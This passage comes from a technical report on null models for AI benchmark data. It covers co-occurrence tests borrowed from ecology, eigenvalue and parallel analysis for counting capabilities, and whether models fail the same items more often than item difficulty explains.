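Their own method borrows empirical Bayes, an idea from genetics, and uses all the pairs together to judge how surprising each one is. They rescale each pair's C-score to between 0 and 1, sort the scores into ranges, and count how many pairs fall in each range in the real table and in random ones. In a table of 71 beetle species, for example, 13 pairs had scores between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with an average of 3.1 in random tables and an upper 95% limit of 8. The strict version keeps only the excess over the upper limit, which is the 5 most extreme of the 13 pairs, and a looser version keeps the excess over the average. In both versions, each pair must also be significant by itself. Of the 2,485 pairs of beetles, 42 were significant without a correction, 6 with the looser version and 1 with the strict one.

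Gotelli and Ulrich then planted one pair of species with identical rows in each random table. In AI terms, this is a pair of models with the same result on every item. In tables where some species were much more common than others, the tests found the planted pair this often:

| Share of sites where the pair lives | No correction | Looser empirical Bayes | Strict empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
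| 50% | 100% | 52% | 10% |
| 75% | 99% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 91% | 0% | 0% |

The strict method almost always missed two identical rows. Many pairs in these tables already overlap heavily, so one more doesn't make the number of such pairs unusual. The method did better on tables where species were about equally common, but still found only 17% to 56% of the identical pairs.

When the planted pair occupied half the sites, it also made an average of 22 other pairs falsely significant, each made up of one planted species and one original species. This happened partly because any species that happens to overlap with one planted species must overlap equally with the other. An evaluator should therefore remove near-copies of the same model before testing pairs.

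Another correction uses the largest result in each table. For each pair in each table, the analyst calculates how many standard deviations its co-failures lie above that pair's average over all the tables, including the real one. The analyst then compares every real pair's value with the highest values from each of the random tables. If the null is true for the whole table, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, and 999 random tables are enough. But if one pair does share a flaw, it can still cause false alarms for other pairs.

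Gotelli and Ulrich recommend using outside knowledge to choose which pairs to test. If an evaluator names 12 pairs of models in advance because the two models in each pair share a base model, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and 239 random tables are enough to produce a p-value that low.

Testing pairs one at a time can also miss weak structure spread across many pairs. In 107 of the 272 published tables that Gotelli and Ulrich examined, the C-score for the whole table was significant, but they found no strongly separated pairs.

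### Planting structure in your own table

None of these published rates will apply exactly to a new benchmark, but an evaluator can estimate both error rates with artificial tables of the same size:

1. Choose a recipe for tables without the claimed structure. It should include everything the evaluator counts as already explained, such as differences in ability and difficulty.
2. Generate 1,000 tables and run the whole analysis on each, including the selection of pairs and any correction. The share with a significant result is the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.
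3. Plant structure of a known size in new tables from the same recipe. For a shared flaw, choose some models and items and make those models fail those items.
4. Repeat this with larger and smaller flaws, and record how often the analysis finds each one. This share is the power.

Each set of 1,000 artificial tables requires about a million randomizations, because each table needs 999 random ones. At the speed Godard and Neal measured for fastball, this would take roughly one to ten hours for tables with 72 models and 5,000 items.

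If the test fixes both totals, the simulated data shouldn't come only from the Rasch model, because the simulation would then only check that the program works. Molina and Stone recommend changing one assumption at a time, by increasing amounts. An evaluator could start with equal item slopes, let them vary between 0.8 and 1.25, then between 0.5 and 2, and see when false alarms become common. The evaluator should introduce guessing and near-duplicate items in the same way.

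The size of the planted flaw should be measured by the excess co-failure it produces, because the number of affected items can be misleading. Suppose 72 equally able models each fail an item 30% of the time, and a flaw makes some of them always fail it. If the flaw affects two models, their co-failures exceed the both-totals null's prediction by 0.90 per affected item. If it affects 36, the excess for each affected pair is 0.58, because the lower item total makes the item look harder. If it affects all 72, the excess is zero and the test can't detect the flaw, however many items it covers.

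The simulation also shows that correcting for multiple tests makes a flaw harder to detect. Suppose the null predicts an average of 30 co-failures for a pair of models, with a standard deviation of 4. For the test to detect a flaw 80% of the time, the flaw must add about 10 co-failures if the evaluator chose that pair in advance, or about 20 if the evaluator tests all 2,556 pairs with Bonferroni's correction. At the excess of 0.90 co-failures per item given above, the flaw would have to cover 11 items in the first case and 22 in the second.

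If plausible differences in item slopes raise the false-alarm rate to 20%, collecting more data will probably raise it further, as Ulrich and Gotelli found with larger tables. The evaluator should switch to a null model that includes unequal slopes and rerun the simulation.

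## How can one tell whether a benchmark measures more than one capability?

If a benchmark measures a single capability, AI models that do well on some items should tend to do well on the rest. If it measures two, such as coding and law, the items should form two groups, with stronger correlations within each group than between the groups. Evaluators therefore look for groups in the correlations between items. As with pairs of models, it is hard to know how much grouping to expect when the benchmark measures only one capability.

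### Eigenvalues and factors

Two items have a correlation of 1 if exactly the same AI models pass both, and 0 if passing one is unrelated to passing the other. A benchmark with n items has an n-by-n matrix of correlations, which is usually too large to read, so analysts summarize it with eigenvalues. To see what these are, suppose an analyst rescales every item to have a variance of 1, gives each item a weight, and adds up the weighted results to get one score per AI model. The first eigenvector is the set of weights that makes these scores vary most, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the variance of those scores. The second eigenvector gives the most variable scores that are uncorrelated with the first ones, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to n, so dividing an eigenvalue by n gives its share of the total variance.

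Suppose a benchmark has 50 coding items and 50 law items, with a correlation of 0.3 between items in the same group and 0.1 between items in different groups. The first eigenvector of the correlation matrix weights all the items equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 49 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.1 = 20.7. The second gives positive weights to coding items and negative weights to law items, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 49 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.1 = 10.7. The other 98 eigenvalues are all 0.7. An analyst would probably conclude that there are two factors, which are hidden variables that explain the correlations. The weights, often called loadings, show which items go with each factor.

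### How large can an eigenvalue be by chance?

With a limited number of AI models, some items will correlate by luck, and this produces large eigenvalues even if every result is independent of every other. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out how large. In a big table of independent results, nearly all the eigenvalues lie below

(1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of items divided by the number of rows.

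For 391 items and 24 AI models, this upper edge is 25.4. It is so high because a correlation matrix computed from 24 rows has at most 23 eigenvalues above zero, and these must add up to 391, so they average 17.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the formula with random tables. In a common version, the analyst shuffles each column separately, computes the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. A factor counts as real if its eigenvalue is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. Shuffling a result matrix this way is the item-totals null.

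Both methods assume that the columns are independent. This is reasonable when the rows are repeated runs of one AI model, because its knowledge doesn't change between runs. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports twelve sets of such runs with five small AI models, in which every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices as it writes). In all twelve sets, every eigenvalue was below the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

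Ali then ran Qwen2.5-7B 100 times, using one seed for all the questions in each run. Among the 41 questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others, the largest eigenvalue was 10.0, against an edge of 2.7, and three others were above the edge. Each run used the same random numbers for every question, so if they led the model to choose B on one multiple-choice question, they tended to do so on the others. The model therefore tended to get the questions whose correct answer was B right or wrong together. The correct letter explained 73% of the variance in the loadings on the largest factor. The effect didn't show up in the number of correct answers per run, because a run that gained on the B questions lost on the others.

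Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect when every question in a run used the same ones. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but its results were still more alike in runs that shared an example. An evaluator who didn't know how the runs were set up could have mistaken any of these patterns for evidence that a group of questions needs the same knowledge.

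The test is good at detecting weak correlations spread over many questions, because the correlation matrix of n questions that all correlate at r has a largest eigenvalue of 1 + (n − 1)r, which grows with n. It is poor at detecting small groups of correlated questions. When Ali planted a shared factor in nine questions, the test found it at most a quarter of the time, even at the greatest strength tried.

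### Why different AI models always produce a first factor

Independence between items is the wrong null when the rows are different AI models. Suppose half the AI models pass every item with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4, so the items are correlated only because stronger AI models are more likely to pass them. The average pass rate is 0.6, so each item has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The pass probabilities have variance 0.04, so the correlation between any two items is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. With 100 items and 1,000 AI models, the first eigenvalue is about 17.5, while the upper edge expected under independence is about 1.7, so parallel analysis would keep this factor every time.

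A large first factor shows that AI models differ in overall ability, which evaluators usually know already, but not why scores on different items are correlated. Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would arise if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. An AI model trained on more text of every kind could likewise improve at many separate skills at once.

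Some evaluators cite a high reliability index as evidence that a benchmark measures one thing. A common index for pass/fail items is KR-20, short for Kuder–Richardson formula 20:

KR-20 = [n/(n − 1)] × [1 − Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) / V],

where p_j is the share of AI models that pass item j and V is the variance of the model totals. It estimates how closely the totals would agree with totals from another set of similar items.

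The item totals determine every p_j, and the model totals determine V. Every table with the same totals therefore has the same KR-20, so testing it against the both-totals null always gives a p-value of 1. For example, KR-20 is about 0.53 for the small table at the start of this report and for every rearrangement that keeps its totals. The ecologists' variance ratio could not vary under this null for the same reason. The fraction in the KR-20 formula is one divided by that ratio, with items in place of species and AI models in place of islands.

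KR-20 also can't distinguish one capability from two. If half the AI models pass each item in the coding and law example, KR-20 is 0.96. It would also be 0.96 if all 100 items belonged to one group and every pair correlated at about 0.2, because KR-20 depends here only on the average correlation between items.

### One skill can produce two factors

Differences in ability explain the first factor. With pass/fail data, a single skill can also produce a large second eigenvalue, so a second eigenvalue higher than chance does not show that the benchmark measures another capability.

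Suppose ten AI models take a test with 50 easy items and 50 hard ones. The best model passes every item, the worst passes none, and the other eight pass all the easy items and none of the hard ones. A single skill explains all these results. Any two easy items have a correlation of 1, as do any two hard items, because the same models pass both. But an easy item and a hard item have a correlation of only 1/9, because eight of the ten models pass the easy one and fail the hard one. The first two eigenvalues are therefore 50 + 50/9 = 55.6 and 50 − 50/9 = 44.4. Both exceed the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 17.3, so an analyst who used that edge as the cutoff would report two factors. If the hard items were proofs and the easy ones arithmetic, the analyst might call the second factor "mathematical reasoning", even though a difference in difficulty is enough to produce it.

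Differences in item difficulty can produce an extra factor even when a benchmark measures only one capability. Psychologists call this a difficulty factor, and Ferguson described the problem in 1941. Two pass/fail items can correlate perfectly only if the same number of AI models pass both, so items of similar difficulty correlate more strongly with each other than with easier or harder items.

An analyst who wants to claim a second capability therefore needs a one-skill null, which allows for both ability and difficulty. The both-totals null fully accounts for the example because only one table has those totals, so every random table has the same second eigenvalue as the real one. But in real data, unequal item slopes and guessing violate that null's assumptions. Analysts therefore usually fit a one-skill model that allows for unequal slopes and guessing, generate tables from it, and compare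 their eigenvalues with the real ones.

### Twenty-four AI models and five hundred questions

Ali used this method to look for a second capability in 24 AI models, the largest with 22 billion parameters. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general and academic knowledge, ten from each of 50 subjects. Each model answered every question four times, with the options shifted by one letter each time so that the correct answer appeared once at each of A, B, C and D.

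The analysis used only the questions that some AI models passed and others failed, which numbered 460 with the options in their original order. Ali fitted several one-skill nulls and kept those whose random tables had a first eigenvalue similar to the real one, because a null that can't reproduce the differences in overall ability is a poor guide to other structure in the results. The both-totals null failed this check. Three nulls that allowed for guessing passed it, and the real second eigenvalue, 49.9, was higher than in 99% of the random tables from each. A test of the second, third and fourth eigenvalues together, corrected for the use of three eigenvalues, gave p = 0.002.

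The AI models' scores on this factor rose with how often they answered A (a correlation of 0.76) and fell with how often they answered D (−0.90). A model that guesses A whenever it is unsure will pass more of the questions whose answer is A, and so appear to know more about them. This habit affects the result matrix even though the matrix doesn't record which letters the models chose, and the factor could easily have been reported as a second capability.

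The rotations separated the effect of the answer's letter from the effect of the question's content. Suppose a question's correct answer moves from B to C. Its loading on the factor should stay about the same if it depends on content, but should become similar to the loadings of questions whose answer was originally C if it depends on the letter. Across the three rotations, the new loadings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with the letter's original loadings and −0.06 to 0.16 with the question's own original loading, which indicates that the factor almost entirely reflected the letter of the correct answer.

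Most of the excess came from one AI model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. When Ali removed it, the second eigenvalue fell from 49.9 to 35.0, below the 40.1 that only 1% of random tables for the remaining 23 AI models exceeded. Removing any other AI model left the eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4. With only 24 rows, one unusual row can create a factor. However, Ali looked for the responsible AI model only after seeing the result, and a smaller excess in the fourth eigenvalue remained after it was removed (p = 0.003).

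One of the nulls that failed to explain the factor included letter preferences, but only when an AI model was guessing. Ali also built a null in which the preference affects every answer, including those the model partly knows. The joint test no longer rejected this null (p = 0.079), though the second eigenvalue was still unusually high when tested alone (p = 0.010). The null also failed to reproduce how often AI models got a question right in exactly one rotation or in all four, so it doesn't fully explain the results.

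### What was left after the letters

To remove the effect of guessing by letter, Ali counted a question as passed only if the AI model got it right in all four rotations. A model that always guesses A never passes by guessing. One that guesses all four letters equally often passes 1 time in 256, the highest rate possible with any fixed letter preference.

Under this rule, 391 questions still divided the AI models, and the second eigenvalue was 29.0. That value is ordinary for a one-skill null with unequal slopes, which produced random tables with a median second eigenvalue of 28.2. An analyst who assumed independence might have claimed a second capability, because 29.0 is above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 25.4.

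This factor reflected question difficulty rather than separate kinds of knowledge. Its loadings differed between academic subjects more than chance would predict (p = 0.001), but they also followed how many AI models passed each question, and some subjects had harder questions. After Ali removed the relationship between loadings and pass counts with a fitted curve, the differences between subjects were no larger than expected by chance (p = 0.24).

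The third and fourth eigenvalues were still slightly larger than expected. The joint test gave p = 0.026 against the null with unequal slopes and p = 0.041 against the Rasch model. These values are slightly too low, because the test gave false positives in up to 8.7% of simulated one-skill datasets instead of the intended 5%. After correction, the p-values ranged from 0.017 to 0.057, depending on which one-skill model is assumed to be true.

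Closely related AI models probably explain much of this excess. Before running the joint test, Ali had listed four groups of near-relatives, such as successive releases of the same model. When Ali kept only one member of each group, the result was never significant, whichever members stayed. Removing five other AI models at random left the result significant in all 24 attempts, so the loss of significance wasn't just due to having fewer rows. Later analysis pointed to two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, whose results were the most alike of all 276 pairs after allowing for ability and difficulty. But removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also raised both p-values above 0.05, so the explanation isn't settled.

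The study is weaker evidence that MMLU measures only one capability. Ali planted a second skill in the 125 science and mathematics questions to see how often the test would detect it. The test detected a skill as strong as the general one more than 90% of the time, but one half as strong only about a fifth of the time. The weaker skill raised the median second eigenvalue only from 28.2 to 28.3, so an analyst looking only at that eigenvalue would almost certainly have missed it. These AI models could therefore have a moderately separate scientific ability that the test did not detect.

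The check on the first eigenvalue was also unreliable. When Ali generated data from the Rasch model and fitted the same model to them, the check accepted this correct null in only 23% of cases.

### Benchmark averages and the general factor

Most studies that report a general factor in AI models use each model's average score on whole benchmarks, and averaging makes the first factor look much larger. Suppose five benchmarks have 100 items each, and every pair of items correlates at 0.1, whether or not they are on the same benchmark. Across the 500 items, the first factor accounts for 10% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 50.9). But averaging the same answers within each benchmark cancels most of the item-level noise, so any two benchmark averages correlate at 0.92, and the first factor accounts for 93% of the variance in the averages.

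Averages also hide some kinds of structure. MMLU's correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so a model's preference for answering A hardly changes its score. However, this preference produced the largest unexpected factor in Ali's item-level data.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) did early work in this area. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 AI models. Three later studies used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed ten well-known benchmarks before introducing its own. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied how the general factor changed between generations of AI models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*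 (Kearns, 2025) analyzed the separate tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

| Study | AI models | Scores analyzed | Variance on the first factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmark averages | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmark averages | 90% | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 task averages | 62% | 5 |

All three studies found strong evidence against independence, as one would expect when some AI models are much better than others. This doesn't show that there is only one factor, and parallel analysis is a poor way to find out when the first factor is this large. Krakauer's first eigenvalue was 4.50. The five eigenvalues must add up to 5, which leaves only 0.5 for the other four. The second therefore could not exceed 1.48, the 95% level in shuffled data, which it had to do to count as a factor. The same is true of six of the seven datasets Krakauer tested.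 The exception had six benchmarks but only nine AI models, and its second eigenvalue of 1.49 fell short of the required 1.92.

Parallel analysis can therefore find too few factors or too many. With a few benchmark averages, the general factor accounts for so much of the variance that a second factor can't pass the test. With hundreds of pass/fail items, a difficulty factor can pass even when there is only one skill. A better test would simulate data that already contain the general factor and measure how large the second eigenvalue gets.

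Kearns analyzed far more AI models, so chance correlations were tiny and even small factors were detectable. But the data came from a public leaderboard where many entries are fine-tuned or merged versions of the same few models, and these families could account for some of the five factors.

### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns argues that the dominant factors in the earlier studies stand in for model size (the number of parameters). Kearns tested this by predicting each task score from size and analyzing what was left over. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So size explains part of the general factor, but about four-fifths of the eigenvalue remained. Parallel analysis then suggested six factors instead of five.

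Whether to remove the effect of size depends on the claim. If larger AI models really are better at most things, size is a cause of general ability, and removing its effect also removes some of the ability the evaluator wants to measure, a problem similar to the Narcissus effect in ecology. Removing it makes more sense if the question is whether AI models of the same size still differ in general ability, and Kearns's results suggest that they do.

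Krakauer made a similar adjustment for release date, because newer AI models tend to be better at everything. Removing the trend over time reduced the first factor's share from 90% to 77%.

### Did the general factor fall?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the first factor's share, from 92% among AI models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as AI models becoming more specialized. Each figure comes from seven AI models.

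The decline could also happen without any specialization. Suppose every benchmark measures the same ability plus noise, and the benchmarks correlate at 0.9. The first factor then accounts for 92% of the variance. If the next group of AI models is half as spread out in ability and the noise stays the same, the correlations fall to 0.69 and the first factor's share falls to 75%. Average scores also rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one, which left AI models less room to differ before reaching the maximum. A null model for Krakauer's claim would need to keep the spread of ability in each period.

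For the AI models released from September 2024, Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 on four benchmarks and suggests that reasoning models have added a new dimension. Only four AI models had complete scores, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test this. The value is also a third too high, because the calculation scales the scores using n, the number of AI models, and then divides by n − 1. The corrected value is 1.41. With four AI models, at most three eigenvalues can be above zero, and they average 1.33, so 1.41 is unremarkable.

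Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer concluded that AI models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so after subtracting it, each AI model's five remaining scores add up to nearly zero. If one is above average, the others must be below average overall. Five equally variable scores that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, so Krakauer's average is about what one would expect without any trade-offs.

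Some pairs stood out from this average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions had a remaining correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming had one of 0.53. These might reflect narrower abilities. To find out, an evaluator could generate one-factor data for 19 AI models, subtract the first factor in the same way, and see how often correlations this high appear.

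### Do benchmarks correspond to capabilities?

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used results for more than 4,000 AI models on about 20,700 individual items from six benchmarks to compare six theories of how the items relate. In the simplest, one general ability explains everything. In another, each benchmark measures a separate ability unrelated to the others. They preferred a "bifactor" model, in which every item depends on a general ability and on an ability specific to its benchmark.

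There were too many items to fit at once, so they drew 400 random samples and fitted all six models to each. To check that the more complicated models weren't just fitting noise, they also tested the models on results they had held back. When one pass and one failure were chosen at random, the one-ability model typically gave the pass the higher probability of success 87% of the time, compared with 91% for the bifactor model, which is a real but modest improvement for six extra abilities.

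One of their methods also reduces the problem of difficulty factors. It uses tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two items would correlate if one could observe the continuous quantity behind each pass or failure. In the example with ten AI models, every estimated correlation would be at or near 1, and the second factor would disappear. But the method doesn't allow for guessing, and lucky passes weaken the correlations of hard items most, which can bring a difficulty factor back. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the average score was 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

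Hardy and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark labels mattered by randomly reassigning items to benchmarks, keeping the number of items in each, and fitting the theories again. The flexible theories could still fit well. A good bifactor fit to the real benchmarks is therefore not enough to show that each benchmark measures its own capability, since the model may also fit six arbitrary groups of items. The useful figure is how much worse the fit becomes after shuffling.

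This shuffle leaves every pass and failure where it was, so it tests only whether the labels match the structure in the data, not whether there is more than one capability. If AI models had two abilities that each spanned all six benchmarks, the real labels might match the data no better than shuffled ones. Hardy and colleagues found correlations between items on different benchmarks that none of their six theories fully explained. To test for a second capability, one could generate results from a one-skill model with guessing, run the same comparison of theories on them, and see how often the bifactor model still comes out best.

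The items also measured some benchmark-specific abilities more reliably than others. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for the general ability. It was 0.68 for the ability specific to IFEval, which tests whether AI models follow precise instructions, and 0.62 for the one specific to difficult mathematics. For the other four, it was between 0.25 and 0.29, so an evaluator would learn little from an AI model's scores on those abilities.

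The evidence for a separate capability is strongest for instruction-following, partly because some of it doesn't depend on counting factors. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each ability varied with model size and type of training. AI models that used a chat format, a sign that developers had trained them to follow instructions, were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval and 0.22 units lower on general ability. If IFEval measured only general ability, these models should have scored slightly lower on it. The comparison is observational, so models with and without a chat format may differ in other ways, but an ordinary difficulty factor would not explain why this kind of training is associated with better results on one specific benchmark.

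## Do AI models fail on the same items more often than item difficulty explains?

AI models fail on the same items far more often than they would if every item were equally hard. Difficulty explains much of this overlap, but the amount it explains depends on where the difficulty estimates come from. Estimates based on the same models' results will account for all of the average overlap, whether or not the models share a flaw.

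### Agreement beyond chance

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They compared this rate with 1/(K − 1), the probability that two models agree if they choose at random among the K − 1 wrong answers to a question with K options.

| Leaderboard | AI models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement |
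|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 0.333 | 0.60 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.127 | 0.42 |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. On HELM, a regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

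Under this null, all wrong options are equally tempting. That is unlikely, because test writers try to include plausible mistakes. If one of three wrong options attracts three-quarters of the wrong answers on every question, and the other two split the rest evenly, two independent models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average.

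Tempting wrong options could also explain why more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong. In a hypothetical test, half the questions are plain, with wrong answers spread evenly over three options, and half are tricky, with two models that are both wrong choosing the same option 80% of the time. Weak models that fail 60% of each kind will agree on 57% of the questions they both get wrong. Strong models that fail 5% of the plain questions and 40% of the tricky ones will agree on 79%, because nearly all their joint failures are on tricky questions.

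Tempting wrong options can't explain the most extreme pair, though. The two models in that pair, which agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different answers on only about four of those. Other pairs were given the same options and agreed much less.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency, which uses only passes and failures. Two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ that succeed independently will both pass or both fail on this share of the questions:

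expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is then (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, has the same form but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), summed over the options o, and

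expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(K − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports CAPA for 130 models on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. It sorts the models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. For example, Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a CAPA of 0.04 in their base versions and 0.17 in their instruction-tuned versions.

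The null behind CAPA is the model-totals null plus the assumption that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. This null ignores item difficulty, so in the first section's example with 50 hard items, error consistency is 0.25 even though the two models share no flaw.

Difficulty can also make CAPA rise with accuracy. On a test with four options per question, when CAPA is computed from the chosen answers alone, models that guess on every question have a CAPA of 0. If better models all know the same half of the questions and guess on the rest, their CAPA is 0.33. If they all know the same 90%, it is 0.47. These models all know the same easier questions, but their mistakes are still independent guesses.

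Goel and colleagues checked for the effect of difficulty by grouping questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Average CAPA was about the same in each group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty is not a significant confounder. But each average combines models of every accuracy level, so it doesn't show whether the trend with accuracy holds among equally hard questions.

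Researchers still use nulls that ignore difficulty. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, compares the pass/fail results of 21 models using Cohen's κ, which is the same as error consistency for such data. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of common-sense reasoning, doesn't even adjust for accuracy. For each pair among 12 models, it reports the share of items that both failed. The five most similar pairs are all weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 is in each of the five least similar pairs. Accuracy alone could produce this ranking, since weaker models fail more items and therefore share more failures.

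### Adding difficulty to the null

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on HELM's 14,042 questions and 451 models on 11,994 questions from Hugging Face. They used a one-skill null in which model j passes item i with probability

P(pass) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is the item's slope. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve in the Rasch model. Each answer option is a separate item, which keeps the information about wrong answers and turns HELM's questions into 56,168 items. A model passes the item for a wrong option by not choosing it. The null therefore accounts for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions.

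They then subtracted the fitted probability from each result. For example, a model that fails an item it had a 90% chance of passing gets a residual of −0.9. If two models' residuals correlate positively across items, the models succeed and fail together more often than the null predicts.

They compared this null with three that ignore difficulty: one from Kim and colleagues, one from Goel and colleagues, and their own with d_i set to zero for every item. All three left substantial positive correlations between models. Including difficulty shrank the correlations sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were similar when they used whole questions as items.

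The correlations would have shrunk in much the same way if the models did share flaws, so the shrinkage doesn't show that most of the apparent shared failure was due to difficulty.

### Why the average excess disappears

If f_i models fail item i, the number of co-failures over all pairs of models is Σ_i f_i(f_i − 1)/2. The both-totals null fixes this sum, and therefore the average number of co-failures per pair, as in the earlier four-by-four table.

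Residuals behave in nearly the same way. As with the fitted Rasch model, the pass probabilities for each item add up to its real total, so the residuals e_1, ..., e_m of the m models sum to zero. In Jo and colleagues' fit this is only approximate, because they used the normal curve and added small penalties to keep the estimates stable. Squaring the sum for one item gives

0 = (Σ_j e_j)² = Σ_j e_j² + 2 Σ_{j<k} e_j e_k.

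The squares are positive, so the products for pairs of models must be negative overall. Averaged over all items, if every model's residuals have variance s² and the average covariance between two models is c, this becomes

0 = m s² + m(m − 1)c, so c/s² = −1/(m − 1).

The average correlation is therefore about −1/71, or −0.014, for 72 models and −0.002 for 451, whether the models are independent or have a lot in common.

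Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 72 models are 36 copies of one model and 36 copies of another, and the two are equally accurate. On items where the two groups agree, every model passes or every model fails, so the residuals are zero. On items where they disagree, the fitted probability is one half for every model, so the residuals are +0.5 for the group that passes and −0.5 for the group that fails. The correlation between residuals is +1 for the 1,260 pairs within a group and −1 for the 1,296 pairs between groups. The average correlation is −36/2,556 = −1/71, the same as it would be for 72 independent models.

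In this example, the correlations between individual pairs reveal the copying, but their average doesn't. An evaluator who estimates difficulty from the same models should therefore check how much the correlations vary between pairs. With 14,042 questions, chance gives each correlation a standard error of at least 0.008, so a correlation of 0.2 would be far larger than chance would explain. It might still reflect a second ability or unequal slopes that the null model left out.

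### Whose difficulty is it?

Estimating difficulty from the models' own results can hide a flaw that most of them share, which is another example of the Narcissus effect. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) raises a similar concern about estimates based on a single model, because its errors depend on both the item's difficulty and the model's own weaknesses. Using many models removes the effect of weaknesses that only a few of them have, but not of those they have in common.

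Jo and colleagues showed this by changing which models they included. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests (which combine many decision trees), two were logistic regressions and 15 were small neural networks. When they fitted the one-skill null to the forests alone, the correlations between forests looked like noise, even though the forests shared a design and training data. As they added the other kinds of model, strong correlations between the forests appeared. The same happened when they started with only OpenAI's models on HELM and gradually added the rest.

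Jo and colleagues conclude that shared failure is hardest to measure where it is most common. When the table contained only similar models, the null model's difficulty estimates were extremely low or extremely high for many items, which was enough to explain the agreement. Including models that disagreed with the group moved the estimates toward the middle, and the group then agreed more than item difficulty could explain.

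They also prove that if another set of abilities and difficulties gives pass probabilities that differ from the best fit's by at most ε in total, its distance from the best-fitting values is at most a constant times ε/√h. Here h measures how much the models and items vary in the direction where they vary least. When h is small, very different difficulties can fit the results about equally well.

However, adding more varied models doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. The last models that Jo and colleagues added to the income task were 25 artificial ones that succeed at random, regardless of the item. They included these to represent a world in which all items are equally hard. But on a benchmark that mixes arithmetic with research mathematics, adding random models would make all the real ones appear to share a weakness in research mathematics. The added models need to fail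 more often on items that are hard for the reasons the evaluator wants to allow for.

An analyst can also change the result by making the null more flexible. Jo and colleagues describe a "null ladder", a sequence of nulls in which each one includes the one before as a special case. The first might allow only for accuracy, the next for accuracy and difficulty, and later ones for two, three or more abilities per model. Each null's best fit is at least as good as that of the null before it, so the unexplained part can never grow. Jo and colleagues tried up to 64 abilities, nearly one for each of the 72 models on HELM, and the leftover correlations fell toward zero on both leaderboards.

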